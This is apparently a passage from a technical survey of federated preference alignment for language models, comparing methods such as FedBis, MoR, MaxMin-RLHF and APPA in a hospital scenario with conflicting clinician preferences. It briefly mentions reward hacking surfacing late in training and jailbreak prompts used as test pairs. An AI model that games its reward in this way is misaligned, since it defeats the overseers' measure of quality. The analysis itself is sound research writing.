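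The win rates may overstate how much the summaries improved. In one sample from Wu and colleagues, Gemma-2B trained with FedBis uses 66 words where the instruction allows 50, and adds that an old man smiled, which the post does not mention. This looks like the verbosity that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. The untrained model's and the FedDPO model's summaries of the same post break off in mid-sentence, probably because the output limit was 80 tokens. Some of FedBis's advantage may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. One sample cannot show how common either problem was. Wu and colleagues expect reward hacking to appear as a decline late in training, but they report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results would not show such a decline.

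One selector often beat several. Wu and colleagues tried three base models for the selector with each of the two policies, and FedBis, which uses a single selector, had the highest win rate in four of the six combinations. Five selectors did worse than three in all six. Their explanation is that separate selectors had few differences to capture because the annotators had met regularly to agree on their criteria.

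Each selector in a panel also had less training. All runs lasted 500 rounds with five clients per round, so the FedBis selector received about 2,500 client updates, while each of three selectors received about 830 and each of five about 500. After the warm-up, FedBiscuit's averaging rule, taken literally, moves each of three selectors only about 3% of the way towards its clients' versions in a round, whereas FedBis adopts the clients' average. The comparison therefore does not show whether a panel with equal training would help.

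For question answering, Wu and colleagues took Reddit questions from 18 subject areas, treated the answer with more likes as the preferred one, and spread the data unevenly over 200 simulated clients. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on 805 instructions, and the win rates were corrected for length. FedDPO helped slightly, raising Gemma-2B's win rate from 2.4% to 3.3% and LLaMA-2-7B's from 4.8% to 5.0%. The best FedBis results were 4.6% for Gemma and 5.3% for LLaMA, and the best FedBiscuit results were 4.1% and 5.6%. With error margins of about 0.3 points, these results only weakly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that FedBiscuit is the better method for question answering.

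The server's prompts did not have to resemble the clients' questions. With FedBis, Gemma-2B reached 4.6% using about 44,600 prompts from a safety dataset, but only 3.9% using a much smaller set of Reddit questions. This is mildly encouraging for hospitals whose server cannot hold real medical records, although general questions are a much easier case.

Neither experiment tested preference conflict. The annotators had agreed on their criteria, and the simulated clients differed in their subjects, not in their judges.

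### Why did FedDPO do worse?

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause was the answers in the training pairs. FedDPO trained on the clients' pairs, whose answers came from other models and people, while FedBis trained on answers the policy had written itself. It may be easier to move a model towards the better of two answers it already tends to write.

Experiments with ordinary, pooled DPO support this only in part. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on a fixed set from other sources, using the same reward model to label both. Llama-3's win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own answers and by 3.1 with the fixed set, while Zephyr's rose by 5.6 with its own answers and by 12.7 with the fixed set. But once Zephyr had trained on the fixed set, further training on its own answers added 12.5 points, compared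 with 3.0 for more training on the fixed set. The paper concludes that a model benefits from varied answers early in alignment and from its own answers later. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) hypothesises that a model's own answers help mainly in tasks with an objectively correct result, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing. Summarisation is closer to open-ended writing, so the explanation is plausible for Gemma-2B but does not hold in general.

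If this explanation is correct, FedBis's advantage should shrink in practice. The mismatch in the experiment arose from reusing a public dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues describe clients collecting data by having people choose between two answers from the model to be aligned. Hospitals where clinicians compare two of the model's drafts would have such data, and FedDPO would then start from the model's own answers too.

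### Returning only scores

The clients can also keep their judges on their own machines. The server sends out answers that the policy has just generated, each client scores them, and the server uses the scores for reinforcement learning.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tried this with an international opinion survey, treating each country as a client. The policy estimated how popular each answer option would be, and each client returned a reward for how closely the estimate matched its country's predicted opinions. The server combined the rewards and used them to update the policy with PPO. The choice of rule for combining rewards matters most when countries disagree. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the work to three families of models. In both studies, clients train no policy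 and return only rewards during alignment, but the local judges came from an earlier stage of federated training that did exchange parameters.

As in FedRLHF, the clients must supply feedback throughout policy training, whereas a FedBis client can disconnect once the selector is ready.

In *FedGRPO* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the server chooses which clients to ask. It holds 100 questions with known answers. For each new question, it tests the clients on the 20 most similar ones and consults the two clients that do best. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 0.199 to 0.369, compared with 0.370 for pooled training. In that test, some clients could check answers against known solutions.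 Accuracy was 0.327 when all clients had to rely on reward models trained on their own data. This second setting is closer to learning from human preferences, which have no answer key.

The published formula cannot be exactly the one that produced these results. It standardises the two chosen clients' scores for an answer against each other, so the reward is zero whether both rate the answer correct or both rate it wrong. GRPO usually standardises scores across the different answers to a question, and Zhu, Gu and colleagues probably did the same.

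They report that the clients' scores took up 2.4 megabytes over the whole run, compared with 6.1 gigabytes for exchanging adapters. The 2.4 megabytes excludes the questions the server has to send out, each with eight candidate solutions of up to 2,048 tokens, which take up far more data than the scores.

### Sending each answer to the right judge

A cancer centre's judge may be unreliable on a children's hospital's summaries, so having every client score every answer can add noise. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a router, a small network that selects which client should score each answer. They developed the method, called MoR, for vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

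Each client first trains a reward model on its own preference pairs and keeps it. The clients may use different kinds of model, since nobody averages the reward models' parameters. They then train the router together with FedAvg. The correct output for each training example is the client that supplied it, so the router learns where an example probably came from rather than which client's reward model would judge it best. This suits clients whose inputs differ. If two hospitals saw the same kinds of patients but wanted different summaries, the router would have little basis for telling their examples apart.

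Finally, the server runs GRPO on public prompts. For each answer, it sends the image, the question and the answer to the client that the router selects, and receives one number. Client $k$ standardises its score before returning it:

$$\bar R_k(x,y) = \frac{R_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores on the client's training data, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Raw scores from different clients have no common scale. Suppose one hospital's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and another's average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A raw score of 6 from the first hospital is much higher than 0.5 from the second, but standardising turns them into 0.5 and 1.0, which reverses their order.

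Standardising does not make the scores fully comparable. A high score means an answer is good relative to that client's own data, so a hospital whose collected drafts were mostly poor will score answers too generously. The Bradley-Terry model also leaves a constant free for each prompt, and subtracting a single mean cannot remove these constants. They matter when the router sends two answers to the same prompt to different clients. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this during training by adding a term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

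The policy's answers change as it trains, so Lu and colleagues keep updating the router during GRPO, based on whether its recent choices improved the training objective. They tested the method with three clients. One held questions about diagrams, another about books, maps and posters, and the third about the positions of objects. Average accuracy on these tasks was as follows.

| Judge used to train the policy | Accuracy |
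|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.4% |
| Best single client's reward model | 65.0% |
| Average of all clients' scores | 62.7% |
| One reward model, averaged with FedAvg | 69.7% |
| MoR | 80.0% |
| MoR without router updates | 68.4% |
| MoR without standardised scores | 62.1% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise the 10-point lead over FedAvg, but the gain over the starting model is only 3.6 points. Every other form of training in the table made the model worse. The preferences were also artificial, because the questions were multiple-choice and the correct option always counted as the preferred answer.

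Lu and colleagues got different results in earlier tests, reported in the February 2026 version of the paper. These tests used open-ended questions on medical images, text in images and detailed description, with a language model as the judge. When all clients used the same kind of reward model, simple averaging with FedAvg scored nearly as well as MoR, with 8.25 against 8.58 out of ten on medical questions and 9.05 against 9.06 on text. Router updates made little difference in that setting. A router therefore seems worth its complexity only when the clients' tasks or reward models differ greatly.

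The two versions also differ in whether the reward models leave the clients. In the February version, each client uploaded its whole reward model to the server and downloaded everyone else's. In the May version, the reward models stay on the clients. Sending images out for scoring transfers more data than exchanging LoRA adapters would, but less than exchanging full reward models.

The routes compare as follows. In every case the raw preference pairs stay with the clients.

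| Route | What clients send | Who computes | What the server must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | Policy adapters, every round | Clients train the policy; the server averages | The shared adapter; no prompts |
| FedRLHF | Changes to the policy's parameters, every round | Clients collect feedback and train the policy; the server averages | The shared policy; no prompts |
| FedBis | Selector adapters, every round | Clients train the selector; the server generates answers, labels them and runs DPO | Prompts, the policy and one selector |
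| FedBiscuit | Selector adapters, and validation losses for grouping | As in FedBis, with clients also testing every selector | Prompts, the policy and several selectors |
| Score-only exchange | Scores for each batch of answers | Clients run their judges; the server trains the policy | Prompts and the policy; in FedGRPO also 100 solved questions |
| MoR, May 2026 | Router updates, then standardised scores | Clients train and run reward models and help train the router; the server trains the policy | Public prompts, the policy and the router |
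| MoR, February 2026 | Whole reward models, router updates and numerical encodings of inputs | Clients train reward models and the router; the server scores answers and trains the policy | The policy, the router and every client's reward model |

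## What happens when the parties' preferences conflict?

Most of the methods described so far produce a single policy for all the parties. If the parties differ only in their inputs, one model with enough capacity can learn all their labels. But if two hospitals prefer different drafts for the same chart, a model given only the chart and the two drafts has to favour one draft, so it will be wrong for one hospital however large the model is or however long it trains.

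Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated an extreme case with 40 clients in four equal groups. A language model wrote two answers to each prompt that differed in either level (elementary or PhD) or humour, and each group had a different combination of preferences on the two. A reward model trained with FedAvg predicted 50.4% of the clients' held-out choices, and one trained on the pooled data predicted 50.45%, both about chance. Under FedAvg, accuracy for individual groups ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Because pooling the data did no better, the conflict itself caused the failure, and a better way of exchanging updates could not have prevented it.

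Kim and colleagues then made the groups unequal, so that three quarters of the clients wanted elementary answers while preferences on humour stayed evenly split. A single reward model could then score at most 62.5% (75% on level and 50% on humour), and the FedAvg model reached 61.8%. It predicted 98% of one group's choices and about 10% of another's.

### Why correcting client drift does not help

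Much of the work on differences between clients addresses client drift. During local training, each client's model moves towards the parameters that suit that client best, and averaging the resulting models generally doesn't produce the model that pooled training would have.

A model with one parameter can show the effect. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of comparisons between terse and full summaries. Clinicians at hospital 1 prefer the terse summary 90% of the time, and those at hospital 2 prefer it 20% of the time. The parameter is the reward gap between terse and full summaries, which the logistic function converts into the predicted share of comparisons where clinicians prefer the terse one.

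| Training | Reward gap | Predicted share preferring terse |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 alone | 2.20 | 90% |
| Hospital 2 alone | −1.39 | 20% |
| Pooled labels | 0.20 | 55% |
| Average of the two fitted gaps | 0.41 | 60% |

FedAvg can produce either of the last two results. If the hospitals average their models after every small step, they get the pooled answer of 55%. If each hospital first trains until its model fits its own labels, they get 60%, and the five-point difference is the client drift. Fewer local steps give a result between the two.

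*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduces FedProx, which uses the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2$, where $\theta_t$ is the shared model. Raising $\mu$ moves the result from 60% back towards 55%. In *SCAFFOLD* (2019), each client $k$ stores an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average $c$. During local training, the client replaces its gradient $g_k$ with $g_k - c_k + c$. At the pooled solution, hospital 1's labels pull the prediction up and hospital 2's pull it down, each with a force of 0.35. SCAFFOLD estimates these pulls and subtracts them, so both hospitals stay at 55%.

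According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), the ideal correction brings every client to the same optimum. The parties want this when only their inputs differ, because one optimum can then suit everyone. When their preferences conflict, the pull of 0.35 is the hospital's disagreement with the shared model, and the correction cancels it. At best, these methods change the result from 60% to 55%, although hospital 1 wanted 90% and hospital 2 wanted 20%.

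In a real network, the predictions are not linear in the weights, so averaging the weights does not exactly match either the pooled result or the averaged rewards. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) explains that when clients take different numbers of local steps, FedAvg and FedProx may also minimise a surrogate objective instead of the average loss the parties intended.

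A policy trained on a prediction of 55% is much more one-sided than the prediction itself. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to write either draft, a gap of 0.20 makes the terse draft 88% likely, and a gap of 0.41 makes it 98% likely. Hospital 2 would then mostly receive the draft that its clinicians reject four times in five. On average, clinicians would choose the summary they received over the alternative 55% of the time if every summary were terse, and 85% of the time if each hospital received its own preferred style.

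### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not part of the model's input. The hospital that supplied a label is hidden context, and so is the criterion the clinician had in mind. They prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to such labels ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

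$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of labels, across all hidden contexts, that favour $a$. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with three it can produce a different winner. Suppose three of five hospitals rank a terse draft first, a structured one second and a full one last, while the other two rank the structured draft first, the full one second and the terse one last. The terse draft beats each rival at three hospitals, so its average win rate is 60%. The structured draft beats the terse one at two hospitals and the full one at all five, which averages 70%, so the reward model gives it the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts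 this among the known failures of the Borda count, since the terse draft wins both of its head-to-head votes.

One could defend the structured draft as a compromise because no hospital ranks it last, but it wins only when the full draft, which no hospital ranks first, is also included. Without the full draft, the terse draft wins by three to two. In federated training, each hospital decides which drafts its clinicians compare, so even the weak drafts it chooses can influence the shared model.

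Comparisons also don't record how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

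They also measured the effect on real labels from HH-RLHF. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of label.

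One remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wider where the labels disagree. When answers were ranked by the low end of that range, the better of the two versions tested ranked the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of pairs. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs no record of who gave which label, so hospitals could use it to look for conflicts in a jointly trained reward model.

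Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward model must serve each group. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the labels and prefers the first answer with probability $p_u$, the reward model fits the mixture

$$p^* = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u.$$

For the two hospitals, the mixture is the pooled figure of 55%, which is 35 points from what either wants. When two groups' preferences differ by $\delta$, the mixture lies $(1-\eta_u)\,\delta$ away from group $u$'s preference, where $\eta_u$ is that group's share of the data, so it is always further from what the smaller group wants. If hospital 1 had ten times as many pairs as hospital 2, the mixture would be about 84%, which is 6 points from hospital 1's preference and 64 from hospital 2's.

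Chakraborty and colleagues use this distance to bound the loss from training a policy on the single reward model. They state that, compared with the best policy for group $u$, this policy loses at least a constant times $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences are from the others'. Their proof sketch appears to give the square of this quantity, which is a weaker bound but also grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. The theorem, which they call an impossibility result, rules out matching every group exactly with one reward model, but not finding an acceptable compromise.

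In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 71.6% of its choices but only 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. Most of that drop occurred by a ratio of two to one, when the model predicted 48.8% of the smaller group's choices.

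### How much do clinicians disagree?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model answers to invented mental-health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews traced these differences to clinical philosophies that emphasized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Collecting more ratings from the same psychiatrists would not average such differences away.

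Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% to the individual case and chance.

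The 2.4% measures only how lenient each physician was overall, so it doesn't rule out other stable differences between physicians. A physician who always favoured brevity would pass some answers and fail others, and could still be about as lenient as average. That preference would be part of the 81.8%. The analysis shows that differences in strictness are a small part of the problem, but it doesn't show how much physicians differ in taste.

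Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. In the same data, missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clinicians who see the whole chart might therefore agree more often.

Agreement also depends on what clinicians judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct (mean kappa 0.61, corrected for chance agreement). They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were (0.21 on a similar measure). *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports 77% agreement between physicians who scored answers to cases from NEJM Healer, a tool for teaching clinical reasoning. Judging summaries is partly a matter of taste, so agreement on them may be closer to the lower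 figures.

All four studies compare individual clinicians, but what matters for federated training is whether hospitals differ. If two clinicians in the same hospital disagree as often as two in different hospitals, each hospital's pooled labels will look like the others', and there is no conflict between hospitals to resolve. The hospitals could check this before training by having clinicians at every site label the same few hundred pairs, written from invented charts, and comparing agreement within sites with agreement between sites.

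### Rules for combining the rewards

Parties with conflicting preferences who still want one model need a rule for weighing those preferences. When clients return only scores, the rule is explicit because the server must combine several rewards for each answer into one. FedAvg weights each hospital by its number of preference pairs, which is also a rule but a less visible one.

The mean reward treats all clients equally but lets large gains for some outweigh losses for others. The minimum counts only the client that likes the answer least. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules that connects the two. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and a chosen number $\alpha$,

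$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right),$$

with the plain mean at $\alpha = 0$. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, and as it rises towards infinity, the result approaches the maximum. The family follows from six axioms of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. One of these is symmetry, which means that swapping two parties' rewards leaves the result unchanged.

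Suppose the two hospitals give the following rewards to three drafts of the same summary.

| Draft | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Mean | $\alpha=-1$ | $\alpha=-10$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Structured | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The mean selects the terse draft, while every rule with $\alpha$ at or below −1 selects the structured one. If the policy could write only terse or full drafts, every rule in the table would select the terse one, because there would be no compromise draft to choose.

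These numbers also assume that both hospitals score on the same scale, but the Bradley-Terry model allows any constant to be added to all of a hospital's scores for a prompt. Such a constant doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean score. But if the parties use the minimum, a hospital whose scores all happen to be five points lower is always the worst off, so its scores decide every case. The parties must therefore agree on a common zero before they use any rule except the mean.

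Chakraborty and colleagues use a minimum rule, which at each step finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the policy on that group's reward model. On 50 test questions judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model on data mixed ten to one won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. Much of this difference comes from the imbalance, since a single reward model on evenly mixed data gave win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. Compared with that fairer baseline, the minimum rule gained 8 points for the group the baseline served worse.

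A system that uses a worst-case rule still needs to control client drift when clients train locally. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) combines the two because the rule sets the shared model's objective and drift control determines how accurately the clients reach it.

### Adapting the weights during training

With a fixed $\alpha$, someone has to choose it before training. In APPA, Srewa and colleagues instead let the weights follow how well the policy has served each group so far. The server keeps a history $h_g$ for every group $g$, which starts at zero. After each training step $t$, it updates the history with the group's average reward $\bar r_g$:

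$$h_g^{t} = 0.8\,h_g^{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_g^{\,t}$$

It converts the histories into weights, with a temperature $T$ of 0.1:

$$w_g^t = \frac{e^{(1-h_g^{t-1})/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'}^{t-1})/T}}$$

The reward for training the policy is then

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\,w_g^t r_g^t}\right).$$

With two groups, histories of 0.6 and 0.5 give weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. Histories of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.007 and 0.993, which is almost the minimum rule. A low temperature makes APPA's weights very sensitive to modest gaps, though the better-served group always keeps some weight.

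The last formula resembles that of Park and colleagues, but protects the worst-off group through its weights rather than a negative $\alpha$. APPA's exponents are all positive, which by itself slightly favors groups with high rewards. Since the weights and rewards all lie between 0 and 1, the formula stays close to a weighted mean.

APPA also switches to the plain mean when its fairness index is 0.99 or above. The index is the average over questions of $1/(1+\mathrm{CoV}^2)$, where CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. Two groups with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 on every question have an index of about 0.992, using the population standard deviation. APPA would then weight the groups equally instead of using 0.27 and 0.73, although one still does worse than the other.

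Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on the international survey from their earlier study, here called GlobalQA, and on OpinionQA, where the groups were US demographics. The policy either predicted the share of respondents choosing each option or ranked the options. The table shows the worst-served group's scores for Gemma-2-2B, one of the three models. Higher scores are better, and scores can only be compared within a row.

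| Task | Untrained | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, shares | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| OpinionQA, shares | 0.658 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |

APPA's headline improvement of up to 28% over the mean rule comes from the second row. In that test, the mean rule left the worst-served country below the untrained model, while APPA improved on the untrained model by about 6%. In the other rows, APPA beat the mean rule by 2% to 4%. On OpinionQA ranking, however, the minimum rule gave the worst-served group a higher score than APPA did for both of the other models.

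Part of APPA's lead may reflect how well each training run went. On GlobalQA ranking, APPA also had a higher average score than the mean rule (0.511 against 0.469), even though the mean rule trains directly for the average. The results tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

The larger weakness is that the policy was trained and scored on predicted opinions. Many countries had answered only some of the survey questions, so Srewa and colleagues used the predictions of a model called PluralLLM as each group's opinions. A high score means that the policy matches these predictions, which the researchers did not check against new human answers. The tasks were also multiple-choice, which makes compromise easier because a policy can give 55% to one option and 45% to another, whereas a hospital needs one summary.

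An earlier comparison by Srewa and colleagues, from December 2025, suggests that the choice of rule matters little when groups mostly agree. They tested the mean, the minimum, the maximum and a first version of the adaptive rule on Gemma-2-2B with the same international survey. With a reward based on cosine similarity, all four rules ended at the same average distance from the countries' predicted opinions (0.05) and the same distance for the worst-served country (0.06), even though the maximum counts only the best-served country for each answer. They acknowledge that the survey may favour agreement between groups.

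The first adaptive rule was also probably the same as the mean for most or all of the training when the reward measured distance or similarity between opinions. It switched to the mean at a fairness index of 0.9, and the model already scored 0.97 or more on both measures before reinforcement learning. APPA's higher threshold of 0.99 makes this less likely.

### Who may choose the rule?

No rule is a neutral default. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that every preference-learning objective implies a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Weighting by preference pairs gives the most influence to the hospital that can afford the most labelling, while weighting hospitals equally gives a small clinic as much say as a university hospital with fifty times its patients. If the company that runs the server sets $\alpha$ or the temperature, it decides how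 much one hospital may lose for another to gain. The hospitals could agree on these settings in advance, ideally after seeing how each rule affects summaries of fictional patient charts.

Any rule also gives the parties a reason to misreport. In the table of three drafts, the minimum rule selects the structured draft, which hospital 2 scores at 0.5. If hospital 2 reported 0 for both the terse and the structured draft, the rule would select the full draft, which hospital 2 scores at 0.8 and hospital 1 scores at 0.1. Hospital 2 could get the same result under the mean rule by also reporting 1 for the full draft. Park and colleagues propose charging the parties according to their reports to make honest reporting each party's best strategy. This requires the parties to trade influence over the model for money, which banks might accept more readily than public hospitals.

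Some questions should not be settled by combining the parties' preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on 26,804 blinded choices between answers, made by at least 736 clinicians, and concludes that such choices are a poor proxy for clinical safety. If most hospitals prefer summaries that leave out a drug interaction, a fairer average of their preferences will still favor leaving it out. The parties would need to set such safety requirements separately, before applying any rule that combines their preferences.

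Hospitals can also refuse to take part. In the two-hospital example, a model trained on hospital 2's own labels could give its clinicians the draft they prefer 80% of the time, so hospital 2 has little reason to accept a shared model that writes only terse summaries. The minimum rule and APPA both compare the parties' rewards with each other, but not with what each party could have achieved alone.

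## Can each party have its own version and still gain from the others?

Hospitals can train part of a model together and each adjust the rest, so a hospital whose clinicians want full summaries doesn't have to accept a shared model that writes terse ones. A hospital gains from this only if its personalised model does better than a model trained on its own data alone. Most experiments instead report the gain over FedAvg, which is easier to beat when preferences conflict.

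The designs differ mainly in which part the clients train together. Zhu and colleagues share a LoRA adapter and keep the output layers private, while Jiang and Sarkar share the whole base model and keep the adapters private. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) train one judge for all clients and give it a short vector representing each client's preferences. Kim and colleagues train one shared reward model and let each client fine-tune a copy at the end.

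| Method | Trained together | Specific to each client | Sent by a client in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPDPO | LoRA adapter | Output head, reward head and bottleneck layer | The adapter |
| pFedDPO | All weights of the base model | LoRA adapter | A change to every base weight |
| FedVPA-GP | Selector and encoder | A vector of 32 numbers | Adapter, encoder and a summary of the vector |
| FedGD | Reward model's adapter | A fine-tuned copy of the reward model | The adapter |

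### A shared adapter with private output layers

In FedPDPO, Zhu and colleagues' method, each client freezes the pretrained model and attaches four trainable components. The client shares only one of them, a LoRA adapter, which the server averages with those of the other clients. It keeps the other three private: a bottleneck layer that compresses the model's internal features and expands them again, an output head that turns the features into word probabilities, and a reward head that scores an answer with a single number. In each round, the client first trains the private components while the adapter is frozen, then trains the adapter while they are frozen.

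The reward head changes the DPO loss. Let $\Delta_{\text{policy}}$ be the difference between the two log ratios in that loss, and let $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ be the reward head's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. FedPDPO combines them into one margin:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{policy}} + w\,s\,\Delta_{\text{head}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

The factor $s$ is the average size of $\Delta_{\text{policy}}$ divided by the average size of $\Delta_{\text{head}}$, which puts both on the same scale. The weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, so by the end the reward head contributes more to the margin than the policy does.

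Zhu and colleagues added the head because the reward implied by DPO may generalise poorly when clients' data vary a lot. The head does not generate text, and their accuracy test does not use it, because a pair counts as correct if the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. When the head ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the loss is small and the policy learns little from that pair. Removing the head still lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 81.9% in a test on film reviews with ten clients. The head probably helps indirectly, by improving the features that both heads use.

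In the hardest test, three clients had entirely different tasks: answering questions from web sources, writing Python code and following general instructions. The base model had 82 million parameters. FedPer is an older personalisation method that shares the lower layers and keeps the upper ones private.

| Method | Web questions | Python | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.9% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
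| FedPer with DPO | 55.4% | 88.4% | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| FedPDPO | 58.9% | 91.5% | 69.9% | 73.4% |

FedPDPO beat FedPer by an average of 2.4 points with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, so its advantage is not limited to the smallest model.

Zhu and colleagues write that these results show an advantage over isolated training, but neither their main tables nor their appendix includes a local-only baseline. That baseline matters because each client shares only 0.3 million of the roughly 39 million parameters it trains, less than 1%. A client that trained the same parameters without sharing any might do about as well.

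A test on computer code also suggests that the private components do more than protect against differences between clients' data. FedPDPO reached 92.8% with one programming language per client. Plain DPO reached only 87.2% in the preliminary test where all clients' data were alike, so handling those differences cannot explain the whole improvement.

The clients' preferences in these tests also don't directly conflict. Every film-review client prefers the more positive text, and every coding client prefers the more secure program. FedPDPO's results are therefore evidence about how it handles clients with different inputs, but they don't show what happens when two hospitals have opposite preferences.

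### A shared model with private adapters

pFedDPO, which Jiang and Sarkar proposed, reverses the arrangement. Clients train and share all the weights of the base model, and each adds a LoRA adapter that never leaves its own systems. In every round, a client trains both parts together and uploads only its change to the base model. The hope is that the adapter will absorb what is peculiar to the client, so that the updates reaching the server contradict each other less.

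The analysis treats an adapter as a private shift of the shared weights. If a client has trained its adapter until no small change to it would lower the loss, the client's gradient for the shared weights has no component in the directions the adapter can still move. The adapter has already accounted for the client's disagreement in those directions.

This lets Jiang and Sarkar replace $\kappa^2$, the measure of differences between clients in the FedDPO convergence bound, with a residual difference $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$. In exchange, the bound gains a term $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the adapters are from fully trained. Personalisation improves the bound when

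$$16L^2\eta^2E\,(\kappa^2 - \kappa_{\text{eff}}^2) > C\varepsilon.$$

The left side shrinks with the square of the step size $\eta$, so with small steps the adapters must be very close to fully trained. Also, $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is not always smaller than $\kappa^2$. Jiang and Sarkar give only an approximate proof that it is smaller, which covers clients whose adapters act in similar directions, and say that other cases need measurement. Adapters on the attention layers, whatever their rank, cannot remove disagreement in the model's other layers.

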